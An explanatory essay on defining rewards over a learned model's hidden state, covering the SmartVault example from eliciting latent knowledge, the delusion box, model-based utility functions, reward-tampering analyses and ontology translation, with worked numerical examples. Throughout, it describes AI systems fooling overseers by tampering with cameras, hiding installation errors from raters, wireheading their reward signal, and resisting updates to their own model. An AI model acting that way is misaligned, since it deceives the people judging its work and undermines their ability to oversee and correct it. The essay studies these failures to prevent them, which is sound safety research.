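# Specifying preferences over what a learned model knows but humans cannot read

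## What a predictive model represents and where a reward can be attached

In machine learning, a predictor is a model that forecasts observations, such as the next frames of a video, the next reading of a sensor, or what a person will say next. It is called a learned predictor because its forecasting rule is learned from data instead of programmed. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings until its forecasts match recorded data. Predictors built for planning also take a proposed sequence of actions as input and forecast what the sensors would show if, for example, a robot carried out those actions.

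The model computes many intermediate numbers between its input and its forecast. These numbers make up its latent state, which no sensor shows directly. Some of them may encode facts that the sensors don't record. For example, a model that predicts street-camera footage well probably encodes some information about a cyclist who has just gone behind a bus, because the cyclist will soon reappear on the other side.

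A system that acts also needs a reward function, which scores each predicted outcome, and a planner, which searches through candidate plans and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores best. The planner optimises whatever the reward function measures, so the function's input matters a lot. People mostly care about facts in the world, such as whether a cyclist is safe, and only incidentally about pixels. When a fact shows up in the latent state but not in the observations, it seems natural to put the reward on the latent state, but that state is a long list of unlabelled numbers, and a person cannot tell which of them, if any, concern the cyclist.

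### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its predictor uses the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People judge these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The planner then searches for action sequences whose predicted videos should be judged favourably.

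A person can follow some of the sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated for that, which is why the owner wanted the system. One of the complicated sequences might put a convincing fake on the pedestal and let the thief leave with the real diamond, or it might feed the camera a false picture. In either case, the predicted video shows a diamond and the judges approve. This is usually called tampering, which means making the observations look good without making the facts behind them good.

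The owner could install more cameras, perhaps ones that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because it may stop working once plans become sophisticated enough and because it leaves the owner adding sensors to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system.

If a predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues write that the model "knows" in this sense, and they keep the quotation marks. The inference is strongest when the footage depends on the details of the tampering. A predictor that had learned only "the pedestal always has a diamond on it" would get many of the same frames right without representing the thief.

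### Auxiliary predictions

A model can also make auxiliary predictions, which are predictions of things besides its main output. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) have used them for years, because a network that has to predict many things tends to build a better internal state for its main task. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists predictions of the next reward and of whether an episode is about to end. Another popular auxiliary prediction is how much the pixels in each patch of a game screen will change.

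Most of these fit one template, the general value function. An ordinary value function estimates the sum of future rewards under some way of acting, with later rewards counting for less. The general version puts any signal $c$ where the reward was:

$$v_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, c_{t+k+1}$$

The discount $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how far ahead the prediction reaches, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ time steps. General value functions come from *Horde*, by Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, which presents a robot architecture made of many small learners, each responsible for one question about the world.

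Modayil, White and Sutton (2011) tried the idea at scale in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*. Their robot followed the wall of a pen about two metres across, passing a lamp on each lap, while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions at once. Of these, 212 were predictions of the raw readings of its 53 sensors, each over time spans of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. (With ten readings a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the two-second span and $\gamma = 0.9875$ the eight-second one.) The predictions for a light sensor rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it had passed. Most of the learning happened within half an hour.

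People chose the signals in that experiment, but a network can also choose them. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) trained a second network to pick the signals whose prediction most helped the main task. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind went further. Their agents make extra predictions to which nobody assigns a meaning, and an automated search discovers the rule for updating them. The team later found that some of these predictions signalled upcoming large rewards, and others signalled how random the agent's future choices would be. So people can sometimes work out all or part of what such a prediction means, but only by investigating it.

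### Readable and checkable

We can sort all these quantities by whether a person can say in ordinary words what the quantity is about, and whether anyone can check against data whether it was right. The two properties vary independently, so there are four cases.

| | Data can check it | Data cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person can read it** | What a light sensor will show over the next two seconds | What Alice is thinking |
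| **A person cannot read it** | How much a random function of the screen will change | The hidden state of the game-playing program MuZero |

The random function comes from *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2021). Zheng and colleagues took functions $g$ of the observation with random parameters and used the absolute change from one step to the next, $|g(O_{t+1}) - g(O_t)|$, as their features. From these they built chains of predictions about predictions, many of them conditional on particular actions. In one small example, a node predicts the sum of one feature and the value of a second node, both at the next step, and the second node predicts the discounted sum of another feature. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what such a prediction means in terms of the features. It can still be checked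 by running the agent, computing the features and comparing the result with the prediction.

These predictions also helped agents in Atari games and the 3D environments of DeepMind Lab, about as much as the best hand-made auxiliary tasks did. In a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues blocked the reward from influencing the part of the network that builds the internal state, so that only the random predictions trained it. The resulting agents beat a standard agent whose whole network had learned from reward, so the random quantities must carry information about the games. But a preference needs more than accuracy, because someone could verify such a prediction against the data and still have no opinion about whether a higher value would be good.

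MuZero belongs in the last cell. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes it as a planner that learns a model of a game without being told the rules, and it plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level. It turns past observations into a hidden state $s^0$, then updates that state for each imagined action, $s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. From each $s^k$ it computes a move recommendation, an expected result and an immediate reward. Training compares these three outputs with targets from actual play and from search. It never compares $s^k$ itself with anything, and nothing requires $s^k$ to match the true state of the game.

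*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states into pictures of the board. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the search continued past the end of the game into positions that cannot occur, and the decoded boards became blurry. The program still played at a superhuman level. So a model can plan well even if its hidden states don't always decode into a clear picture of the world, at least where only the result of the game counts.

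### Inaccessible information

Paul Christiano gave the example of Alice the year before the SmartVault report. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Anyone can test its predictions by waiting for her to speak. Since Alice's thoughts cause her words, the model may well contain a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but nobody can test that representation in the same way, and nothing in the training makes the model output it. Christiano calls such information inaccessible.

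Under his definition, information is accessible if people can check it, given other accessible information, or if the simplest model that supplies some accessible facts also supplies it. The second route is called transfer. For example, a model trained to forecast the next minute, hour and day might also be right about the next month. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under both rules, and everything else is inaccessible. What a bank statement will show is accessible, for instance, but how much money the account holder really has may not be. In the SmartVault, what the camera will show is accessible, but the diamond's location may not be.

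The transfer route is the weak part of the definition, because a model's answers about uncheckable matters could be wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano responds that only correct transfer counts. This saves the definition, but it means that the model's user may be unable to confirm whether something is accessible.

The notion matters because people care about many inaccessible things, and ignoring them does harm. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by experiments on easily measured quantities, which would degrade whatever it could not measure, including its code, its customers' goodwill and its ability to hire. He also points out that making things go well for people requires access to one particular quantity, how well things are really going, whereas an AI system can become dangerous by pursuing any accessible long-term goal.

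### Four places for the reward

A designer can attach the reward to the observations, to human judgements of them, to the latent state, or to a report about that state.

A reward on observations fails because it depends only on what the camera shows, not on where the diamond is. Suppose the SmartVault earns 1 if the camera shows a diamond at the end of the night and 0 otherwise. If real guarding keeps the diamond in view 95% of the time and a looped recording shows a diamond 99.9% of the time (the numbers are invented), the expected rewards are 0.95 and 0.999, so the planner picks the recording.

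A human judge who sees only the footage has to give identical footage the same score, so the reward is still a function of the observations, though one that makes finer distinctions. Showing the judge the plan too helps, but only if the judge can follow it.

Three years before the SmartVault example, Christiano worked through this failure for a more complete design. He meant the design as a benchmark, a plausible but possibly unsafe recipe for powerful AI that any safe design would have to compete with. The design trains three things in parallel. A generative model learns to predict observations from actions. A reward model learns from people, who score sequences of actions and predicted observations, including the sequences the system rates as most promising. A policy and a value function learn to choose actions by searching through predicted futures, much as game-playing programs do.

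The people doing the scoring could judge whether humans are still in control, but from a screen they can at best tell whether humans appear to be. They could instead judge whether the resulting world is good, but they would have to assess an entire world, far in the future, from a narrow set of observations. Either way, appearances can differ from the facts, and the planner will find those differences because it searches for whatever the judges rate highly, which in effect includes deceptions they will miss. Sensor readings are subject to far fewer constraints than the state of the world, so falsifying the readings will often be the easier way to get a high score. For instance, a plan could enlist an outside attacker to corrupt the sensor, and a person who checked the system's own actions might see nothing wrong.

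Christiano adds a second class of problems, which would remain even if the scores were right. The trained networks may pursue goals that only correlated with high scores in training. The two classes overlap because the reward model may give very high scores to strange observations that training never included, and a system can reach the strangest of those only after it has gained considerable control over its own inputs.

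The argument above is informal, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a simpler version mathematically. It considers training from human ratings when the raters see only part of what happened. In one simple example, an agent installing software can add a command that discards the error messages. The rater then sees a log with no errors and cannot tell whether the agent skipped an installation or tried it and hid the failure. Unless the rater is suspicious enough, hiding the errors is the best policy for getting high ratings.

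Systems with the benchmark's general shape are still being built. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes systems that feed predicted video to a vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) and use its output as the reward. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, trained a robot arm's controller this way. A video model predicted what the arm's camera would show, GPT-4o judged from the predicted frames whether the arm had done its task, and that yes-or-no verdict was the reward. On a real arm, success at putting an eggplant into a blue sink rose from 4% to 72%. But Sharma and colleagues list false verdicts from the judge among the method's limitations, and warn that a controller may exploit "hallucinated physics", movements that succeed only in the video model's inaccurate predictions.

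Moving the reward to the latent state removes the need for a judge, and some planners already do this. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes a set-up in which an encoder turns a picture of the goal into a latent state $\mathbf{z}_g$, the predictor computes the latent state $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_T$ to which a plan would lead, and the planner picks the plan with the smallest squared distance $\|\hat{\mathbf{z}}_T - \mathbf{z}_g\|^2$. Nobody has to read either vector, but the goal is still the encoding of an image. A plan that ends with a perfect forgery in front of the camera produces the same image, and so the same encoding, as a plan that keeps the diamond. With an accurate predictor, both plans would get the same score. To tell them apart, the reward would have to depend on the part of a richer latent state that tracks the diamond itself, and someone would have to find that part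 or build the predictor from readable steps to begin with.

The remaining place to attach a reward is a report. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first working out what is going on and then producing a video from that. They propose adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the first step and answers questions in human language. Asked "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", a good reporter would answer no in the case of the fake, and the judges could reject the plan without understanding how the trick works. But people have to supply the reporter's training answers, in situations simple enough for them to be sure what happened. In those situations, a reporter that translates the latent state (a direct translator) can give exactly the same answers as one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video (a human simulator).

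## Defining a reward on a model's internal state

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed defining the reward on a model's latent state almost a decade before the SmartVault. The proposal was an answer to the delusion box, a 2011 thought experiment about agents that can rewrite their own observations.

### The delusion box

In this literature, an agent is a program that picks actions to maximise its expected utility, a score computed from what has happened so far. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* places a box between such an agent and its environment. At each step the environment produces an observation $o^e$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At first $d$ leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it as part of its action. The box represents any shortcut that gives a capable system control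 of its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

Suppose the reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation. If the box exists, the agent can program it to deliver 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is then worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, where the second term generously assumes full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

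$$p > p\,\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the threshold is two thirds. Exploration can bring $p$ as close to 1 as necessary, so any average below 1 eventually gives the agent a sufficient incentive. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a full proof.

They reach the same conclusion for an agent with a goal defined on its observations, and for one that scores points by predicting its next observation. The first can program the box to show the goal achieved, and the second can program it to show something trivially predictable. Both cut themselves off from the world, whereas the reward-maximising agent only has to overwrite the reward and can still see everything else. An agent that maximises what it learns about its environment is the exception. It has no use for constant delusion, since data it wrote itself can't teach it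 much. But that objective doesn't help someone who wants a diamond guarded.

### Hibbard's two steps

In Hibbard's example, he cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on a mental model inferred from what he saw and heard, and he proposes to compute an agent's utility in the same way.

The first step is to infer a model of the environment. Write $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ for the history of actions and observations so far. The candidate models $q$ are programs that can make random choices and have internal variables of their own. The agent selects

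$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q \in Q} \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of candidates and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$ given the actions in $h$. For instance, a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 at every step gives the sequence 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. The prior $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior. No known algorithm finds the best program in general, so a real agent would have to settle for a good one.

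The second step computes utility from the chosen model, $q_0 = \lambda(h)$:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z \in Z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

Each $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal variables, and $Z$ is the set of all of them. $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ is the probability that the model's internal history was $z$, given that the model produced $h$. The function $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ expresses the designer's preference and can depend on internal variables that no sensor shows. The sum is the expected value of $u_{q_0}$, given everything the agent has done and seen.

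Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, computes $P(z \mid h, q_0)$ by multiplying the probability that the model follows $z$ under the given actions by the probability that $z$ leads to the given observations, then dividing by the sum of these products over all $z$. If the score depends on a single yes-or-no variable, only two terms remain.

The history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. So, unlike a reward on observations alone, a reward of Hibbard's kind can give the same picture a high score after an ordinary night and a low one after the agent has tampered with the camera.

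### Two plans under three rewards

The invented numbers for the SmartVault, with a few more added, show how this works. Suppose the model has an internal variable $D$, which is 1 if the diamond is on the pedestal at the end of the night, and another, $W$, which is 1 if the picture it is about to generate contains a diamond. The planner is comparing an honest plan, which guards the room, with a tampering plan, which feeds the camera a recording. The model's probabilities are:

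| Diamond | Camera | Honest plan | Tampering plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Shows a diamond | 0.95 | 0.0999 |
| Present | Shows none | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Gone | Shows a diamond | 0 | 0.8991 |
| Gone | Shows none | 0.04 | 0.0009 |

A reward on the camera favours tampering, as before, by 0.999 to 0.95.

When the reward is defined on $D$, Hibbard's formula gives a picture with a diamond a value of $0.95/0.95 = 1$ after the honest plan, because in this example the diamond is then certain to be there. A picture without one has a value of $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$, because the camera sometimes fails. The plan's expected utility is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.96$. After the tampering plan, a picture with a diamond has a value of $0.0999/0.999 = 0.1$, and so does a picture without one, so the expected utility is 0.1. For both plans, the expected utility equals the probability that the diamond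 is there.

But suppose the designer mistakenly attaches the reward to $W$, which is a latent variable in the model but tracks the camera.

| Reward on | Honest plan | Tampering plan | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's picture | 0.95 | 0.999 | Tampering |
| $D$, the diamond | 0.96 | 0.10 | Honest |
| $W$, the coming picture | 0.95 | 0.999 | Tampering |

So defining the reward on the model's internal state helps only if it uses the right variable. A designer could easily choose the wrong one, because $D$ and $W$ agree 99% of the time on honest nights. Compared with records of ordinary nights, both would look like excellent indicators of a safe diamond.

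Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard, and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its own reward signal. If the utility depends only on the inner state, the delusion does not affect the expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by creating one. Their counterexample is a utility function that takes the whole state as input but returns the reward as altered by the delusion. An agent with that function gets maximum utility by fixing the signal at 1, even though its utility is formally a function of the state.

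They also show that small errors do limited damage. If no delusion can change the utility by more than $\epsilon$, then each plan's expected utility is within $\epsilon$ of what it would be without delusions, so the planner's choice falls at most $2\epsilon$ short of the best plan's intended utility. In the diamond example, $\epsilon$ is 0 for $D$ and 1 for $W$. But the bound has to hold for every state and every form of tampering, including forms nobody has thought of, and a designer who can't read the state has no obvious way to check that.

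### Finding the right variable

How is a designer supposed to write a reward on $D$ before the model exists? Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, the model can be part of the program from the start, and the utility function can refer to its variables by name. If the designer knows nothing at all, it is impossible to define a utility function on the model. (Hibbard adds that one defined on observations would be hardly better off, since it takes knowledge of the environment to say which observations are good.)

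The physical world lies between these, since people know a lot about it but not enough to program a full model. Here Hibbard proposes writing specifications, which the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. They can be text, pictures, sounds, tables of numbers or nearly anything else. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

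He works through this in a toy world with three on-off variables, two of which the agent sees. The agent earns a point whenever its guess matches the third. The specification, written before the agent has learned anything, identifies this variable as "the variable that neither observation shows". The agent can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a delusion box.

The two visible variables usually run through a cycle of seven steps, but two on-off variables have only four combinations, so they cannot track the position in the cycle by themselves. The cycle also usually resumes in the right place after the agent has overwritten its observations for a while, so something unobserved must track the position. The shortest model that fits has a third variable, and the specification matches it. Since the cycle breaks at random in 1% of steps, the agent must keep watching to guess well.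 It is right 99% of the time if it watches, and about half the time if it keeps the box on. In a second toy world, the score depends on predicting a visible variable one step ahead, and the corresponding figures are 87.5% and 50%. The agent does not use the box in either world.

Accurate observations directly help these agents because their score depends on guessing. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned the model would gain nothing more from observing. A reward on the latent state removes the agent's reason to falsify its observations, which is weaker than giving it a reason to keep them accurate. Hibbard also acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof.

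Matching the specification to the model is the weakest part of the proposal. In the toy world, the model has three environment variables and exactly one fits the specification. Hibbard says that a specification may match nothing, or several things. If it matches nothing, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. A match may also change as the agent keeps learning, which is one form of ontological crisis. Hibbard describes no matching procedure for realistic models and instead assumes that the utility function comes with one. Everitt and Hutter point out that writing a good utility function over the model's state by hand may be very hard when the designers cannot interpret that state, as in a neural network.

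A correct match isn't enough if the model is wrong. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example of an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself when it tries to dry its hair. He regards such failures as simpler than self-delusion, and they would affect any agent that plans with a bad model. By 2015 he had also given up on having designers read human values out of a learned model. He writes in his book that people do not know how to understand human behaviour by examining such a model, and he proposes questioning the simulated people inside it instead.

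### Belief-based rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) adapts Hibbard's idea to agents that learn by reward. The agent has a predictive model that condenses past observations and actions into a belief state $B_t$, which contains the information needed to predict what comes next. The belief state might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is a function of this state, $R_t = R(B_t)$, whereas an ordinary agent's reward is a function of its observations. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so the same reward could in principle be computed from the raw history, but using the belief state is attractive because the model has already done most of the computation.

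In the running example, an agent on a grid earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and by visiting a certain square it can add a fake diamond to its view that stays there as it moves. A reward based on the current view is highest when the agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal. But the view is accurate at first, and the agent can remove the fakes later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict what the agent will see. Some function of the model's belief state would therefore reward only real diamonds.

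To analyse incentives, Everitt and colleagues draw causal diagrams in which arrows run from each action to the things it affects and from there to the reward. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through some variable to the reward, the agent cannot get reward by influencing that variable. If there is such a chain, the agent may have an incentive to influence the variable, but it doesn't necessarily have one. An ordinary agent can tamper through the chain that runs from its action to the condition of the camera, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

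Belief-based rewards change the last link in the chain. The reward now depends on the belief state, which is computed from the observation, the previous belief state, the agent's last action and the predictive model. The camera still affects the reward, but less directly. This should be harmless because an accurate model accounts for the agent's own tampering, and so does not represent the fake diamonds as real.

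The diagram can rule out the chain that goes through the predictive model. This matters because the reward depends on how the model encodes its beliefs. Suppose one model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and a later model encodes the same confidence as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function fitted to the first encoding would now reward the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed. Tampering or ordinary further training could cause such a switch. An agent that foresees it may have an incentive to keep its model as it is, and so to resist useful updates.

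Everitt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent score every future with its current model and plan as if that model will keep guiding its actions. They show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its later predictive models if the reward function stays fixed and the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The privacy assumption can fail in ordinary ways, for example if people read the model's internal state and act on what they find. Hibbard's book has a similar safeguard, which fixes the model using the history up to some time $m$ and scores all longer histories with that model.

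None of this ensures that the reward function interprets the belief state correctly, and Everitt and colleagues say their solution works only if it does. Otherwise the agent can "game" the reward function by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. For example, the agent can game a reward on $W$ without corrupting its model, which may be entirely accurate about the theft, because the reward depends on the wrong part of the model. Everitt and colleagues are somewhat reassured that an untampered model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs, which makes the beliefs interpretable in principle.

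The belief state must also contain the relevant fact. Training a model to forecast observations favors representing the diamond only if the diamond's location could affect some future observation. If a forgery were too good for anyone ever to detect, training would not favor distinguishing it from the real diamond.

### Reward heads in current agents

Many of today's agents already compute rewards from the latent states of their predictors, which engineers call world models. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how such a model infers a "belief-like" state from past observations and actions when observations are incomplete. This state is close to Everitt and colleagues' $B_t$. A small extra network, the reward head, then predicts a reward from that state.

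Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built an agent of this kind, Dreamer 4, for the video game Minecraft. They first trained a world model on recorded play, then trained a reward head to predict the recorded rewards from the model's internal state. Finally, they trained the agent's behaviour on play simulated by the world model, using the reward head's predictions as rewards. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning from recorded data alone. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a small network learns to predict reward from the last hidden layer of a frozen world model.

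In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) train a robot controller using a learned classifier that predicts from an imagined latent state whether the robot has succeeded. Training in imagination raised average success on eight simulated tasks from 63.7% to 74.8%. They warn that the trained controller can exploit the world model's prediction errors, and add a penalty for straying far from the robot's original behaviour. The penalty discourages unusual actions but does not affect which feature of the latent state the classifier responds to.

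It is possible to optimise a reward on a state that nobody can read, but what the reward head measures depends entirely on its training examples. Training finds a function of the latent state that fits the recorded rewards, and many functions may fit. If the owner of the SmartVault labelled nights by looking at the camera, $W$ would match every label and $D$ would miss one in a hundred, so training would favour $W$, the wrong variable.

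Better labels would not guarantee that the head computes $D$ either. Suppose the owner opened the vault every morning and labelled each night by whether the diamond was there. On honest nights, the camera in the example never shows a diamond that is gone. A head that gave a reward if either $D$ or $W$ was 1 would therefore match every label, just as $D$ would. It would score the honest plan at 0.96 and the tampering plan at 0.9991.

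## Carrying a preference from one set of concepts to another

In the SmartVault example, the model had a variable $D$ that meant exactly what the owner means by "the diamond is there", and the difficulty was attaching the reward to it. A learned model may have no such variable. Its variables might represent atoms, or patterns in light and pressure that have no everyday name, and further training might replace those variables. The planner then uses a different ontology (a set of concepts or states for describing the world) from the one in which the owner has a preference.

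An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal refers to things that the new model doesn't contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. A goal defined on the agent's inputs would still apply after the switch, since the set of possible inputs stays the same, but de Blanc rejects this approach because inputs are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world.

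Ontology identification is the general task of connecting a goal to a model whose form nobody knows in advance. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a goal about the amount of diamond in the world and describes two ways programmers could get stuck. They may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since quarks could be made of unknown particles. Or they may know what diamond is but not where the agent's model represents it. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that the name covers many problems of differing difficulty. One large group concerns granularity, where the new model describes the same things in finer or coarser detail.

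Hibbard left open how to match a goal to a learned model. De Blanc offers a procedure for this, but it works only for small models.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite state models whose states are hidden. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on $x$ and the previous state. A matrix $T^x$ holds these probabilities, with one column for each previous state. The model then produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state, which are held in a matrix $A$. The old model $O_0$ has $n_0$ states and the new model $O_1$ has $n_1$, but both use the same actions and observations.

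The utility function $U$ gives a number to each old state. To carry it over, de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. This makes $\phi$ an $n_0 \times n_1$ matrix whose columns each sum to 1. The value of a new state $j$ is then an expected value over old states:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_{i} U(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

De Blanc wants the map $\phi$ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing. If the models have identical structure (are isomorphic), $\phi$ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly such a pairing. He expects real cases to be nearly isomorphic, because both models describe the same reality.

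The search also uses a map in the other direction, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse. He borrows the idea of bisimulation from computer science and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, one can translate the current state into old states with $\phi$, apply the old model's $T_0^x$, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should be close to what $T_1^x$ gives directly. A translated state should also lead to nearly the same observations as the original. The best pair of maps minimises

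$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over columns. It is zero when the translated probabilities equal the real ones and grows as the match gets worse. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the dimensions wrong, so the version above follows his description in words. He minimises the sum by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and makes small improvements until it finds no more.

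### Four cells become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it stands in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best of ten runs gave the map below, where each line shows how $\phi$ divides one new cell among the four old ones:

| New cell | Old cell 1 (left end) | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 (right end) |
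|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fifth (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal is to stand at the right end, so $U = (0,0,0,1)$. The translated utility is therefore the last column of the table, $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

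Suppose instead that the goal had been to stand one cell short of the right end, so $U = (0,0,1,0)$. The translated utility is then the column for old cell 3, $(0,0,0.496,1,0)$, which gives the fourth of the five cells full value and the middle cell about half. An agent that can reach either will go to the fourth cell, but it would choose the middle cell over a 40% chance of the fourth and a 60% chance of a cell with zero utility.

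The half value comes from an ambiguity in the old goal. "One short of the right end" and "third from the left" describe the same cell in a corridor of four cells but different cells in a corridor of five. If the programmer had meant the third cell from the left, the agent would walk past it. The old model doesn't record which description the programmer meant.

The translation also loses information in the middle of the corridor. Applying $\phi$ and then $\phi^{-1}$ to an end cell returns the same cell with near certainty, but applying them to the middle cell returns that cell only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always returns one of its neighbours. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models use time steps of different lengths.

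### Adding a false picture

The corridor is a friendly case because the agent can see both ends. A small version of the SmartVault is less friendly. Let the old ontology have two states, "present" and "absent", and let the new one have three: "present", "absent", and "absent, with a false picture". Suppose the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time when one is present, 1% of the time when it is plainly absent, and 99% of the time when someone is feeding it a false picture. With one row for "camera shows a diamond" and one for "camera shows none", the observation matrices are

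$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two familiar states translate to themselves. Let $q$ be the probability with which $\phi$ sends the new state to "present". The translated model then predicts that the camera shows a diamond with probability $0.01 + 0.98q$, while the actual probability is 0.99. The two are equal at $q = 1$, but the divergence is 6.5 bits at $q = 0$, the translation the owner would want. Matching by predicted observations therefore sends "absent, with a false picture" to "present".

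The transition terms don't change this if the only action is to wait and waiting changes nothing. The full sum is 2 bits when the new state is mapped to "present" and at least 8.5 bits when it is mapped to "absent". The translated utility is therefore 1 whether the diamond is there or is gone behind a false picture. The tampering plan from earlier leaves the diamond in place with probability 0.1 and a false picture otherwise, so it would score 1.0, while the honest plan would score 0.96.

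It helps somewhat if the agent can also take an action that exposes the fraud, such as inspecting the pedestal. Inspection changes nothing in the old model, but in the new one it turns "absent, with a false picture" into plain "absent". Mapping the new state entirely to "present" now makes the translated model badly wrong about inspection, and minimising the sum gives a compromise of about $q = 0.68$. The tampering plan's score falls to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.68 = 0.71$, below the honest plan's 0.96, but tampering would still score higher than an honest plan that kept the diamond safe on 70% of nights.

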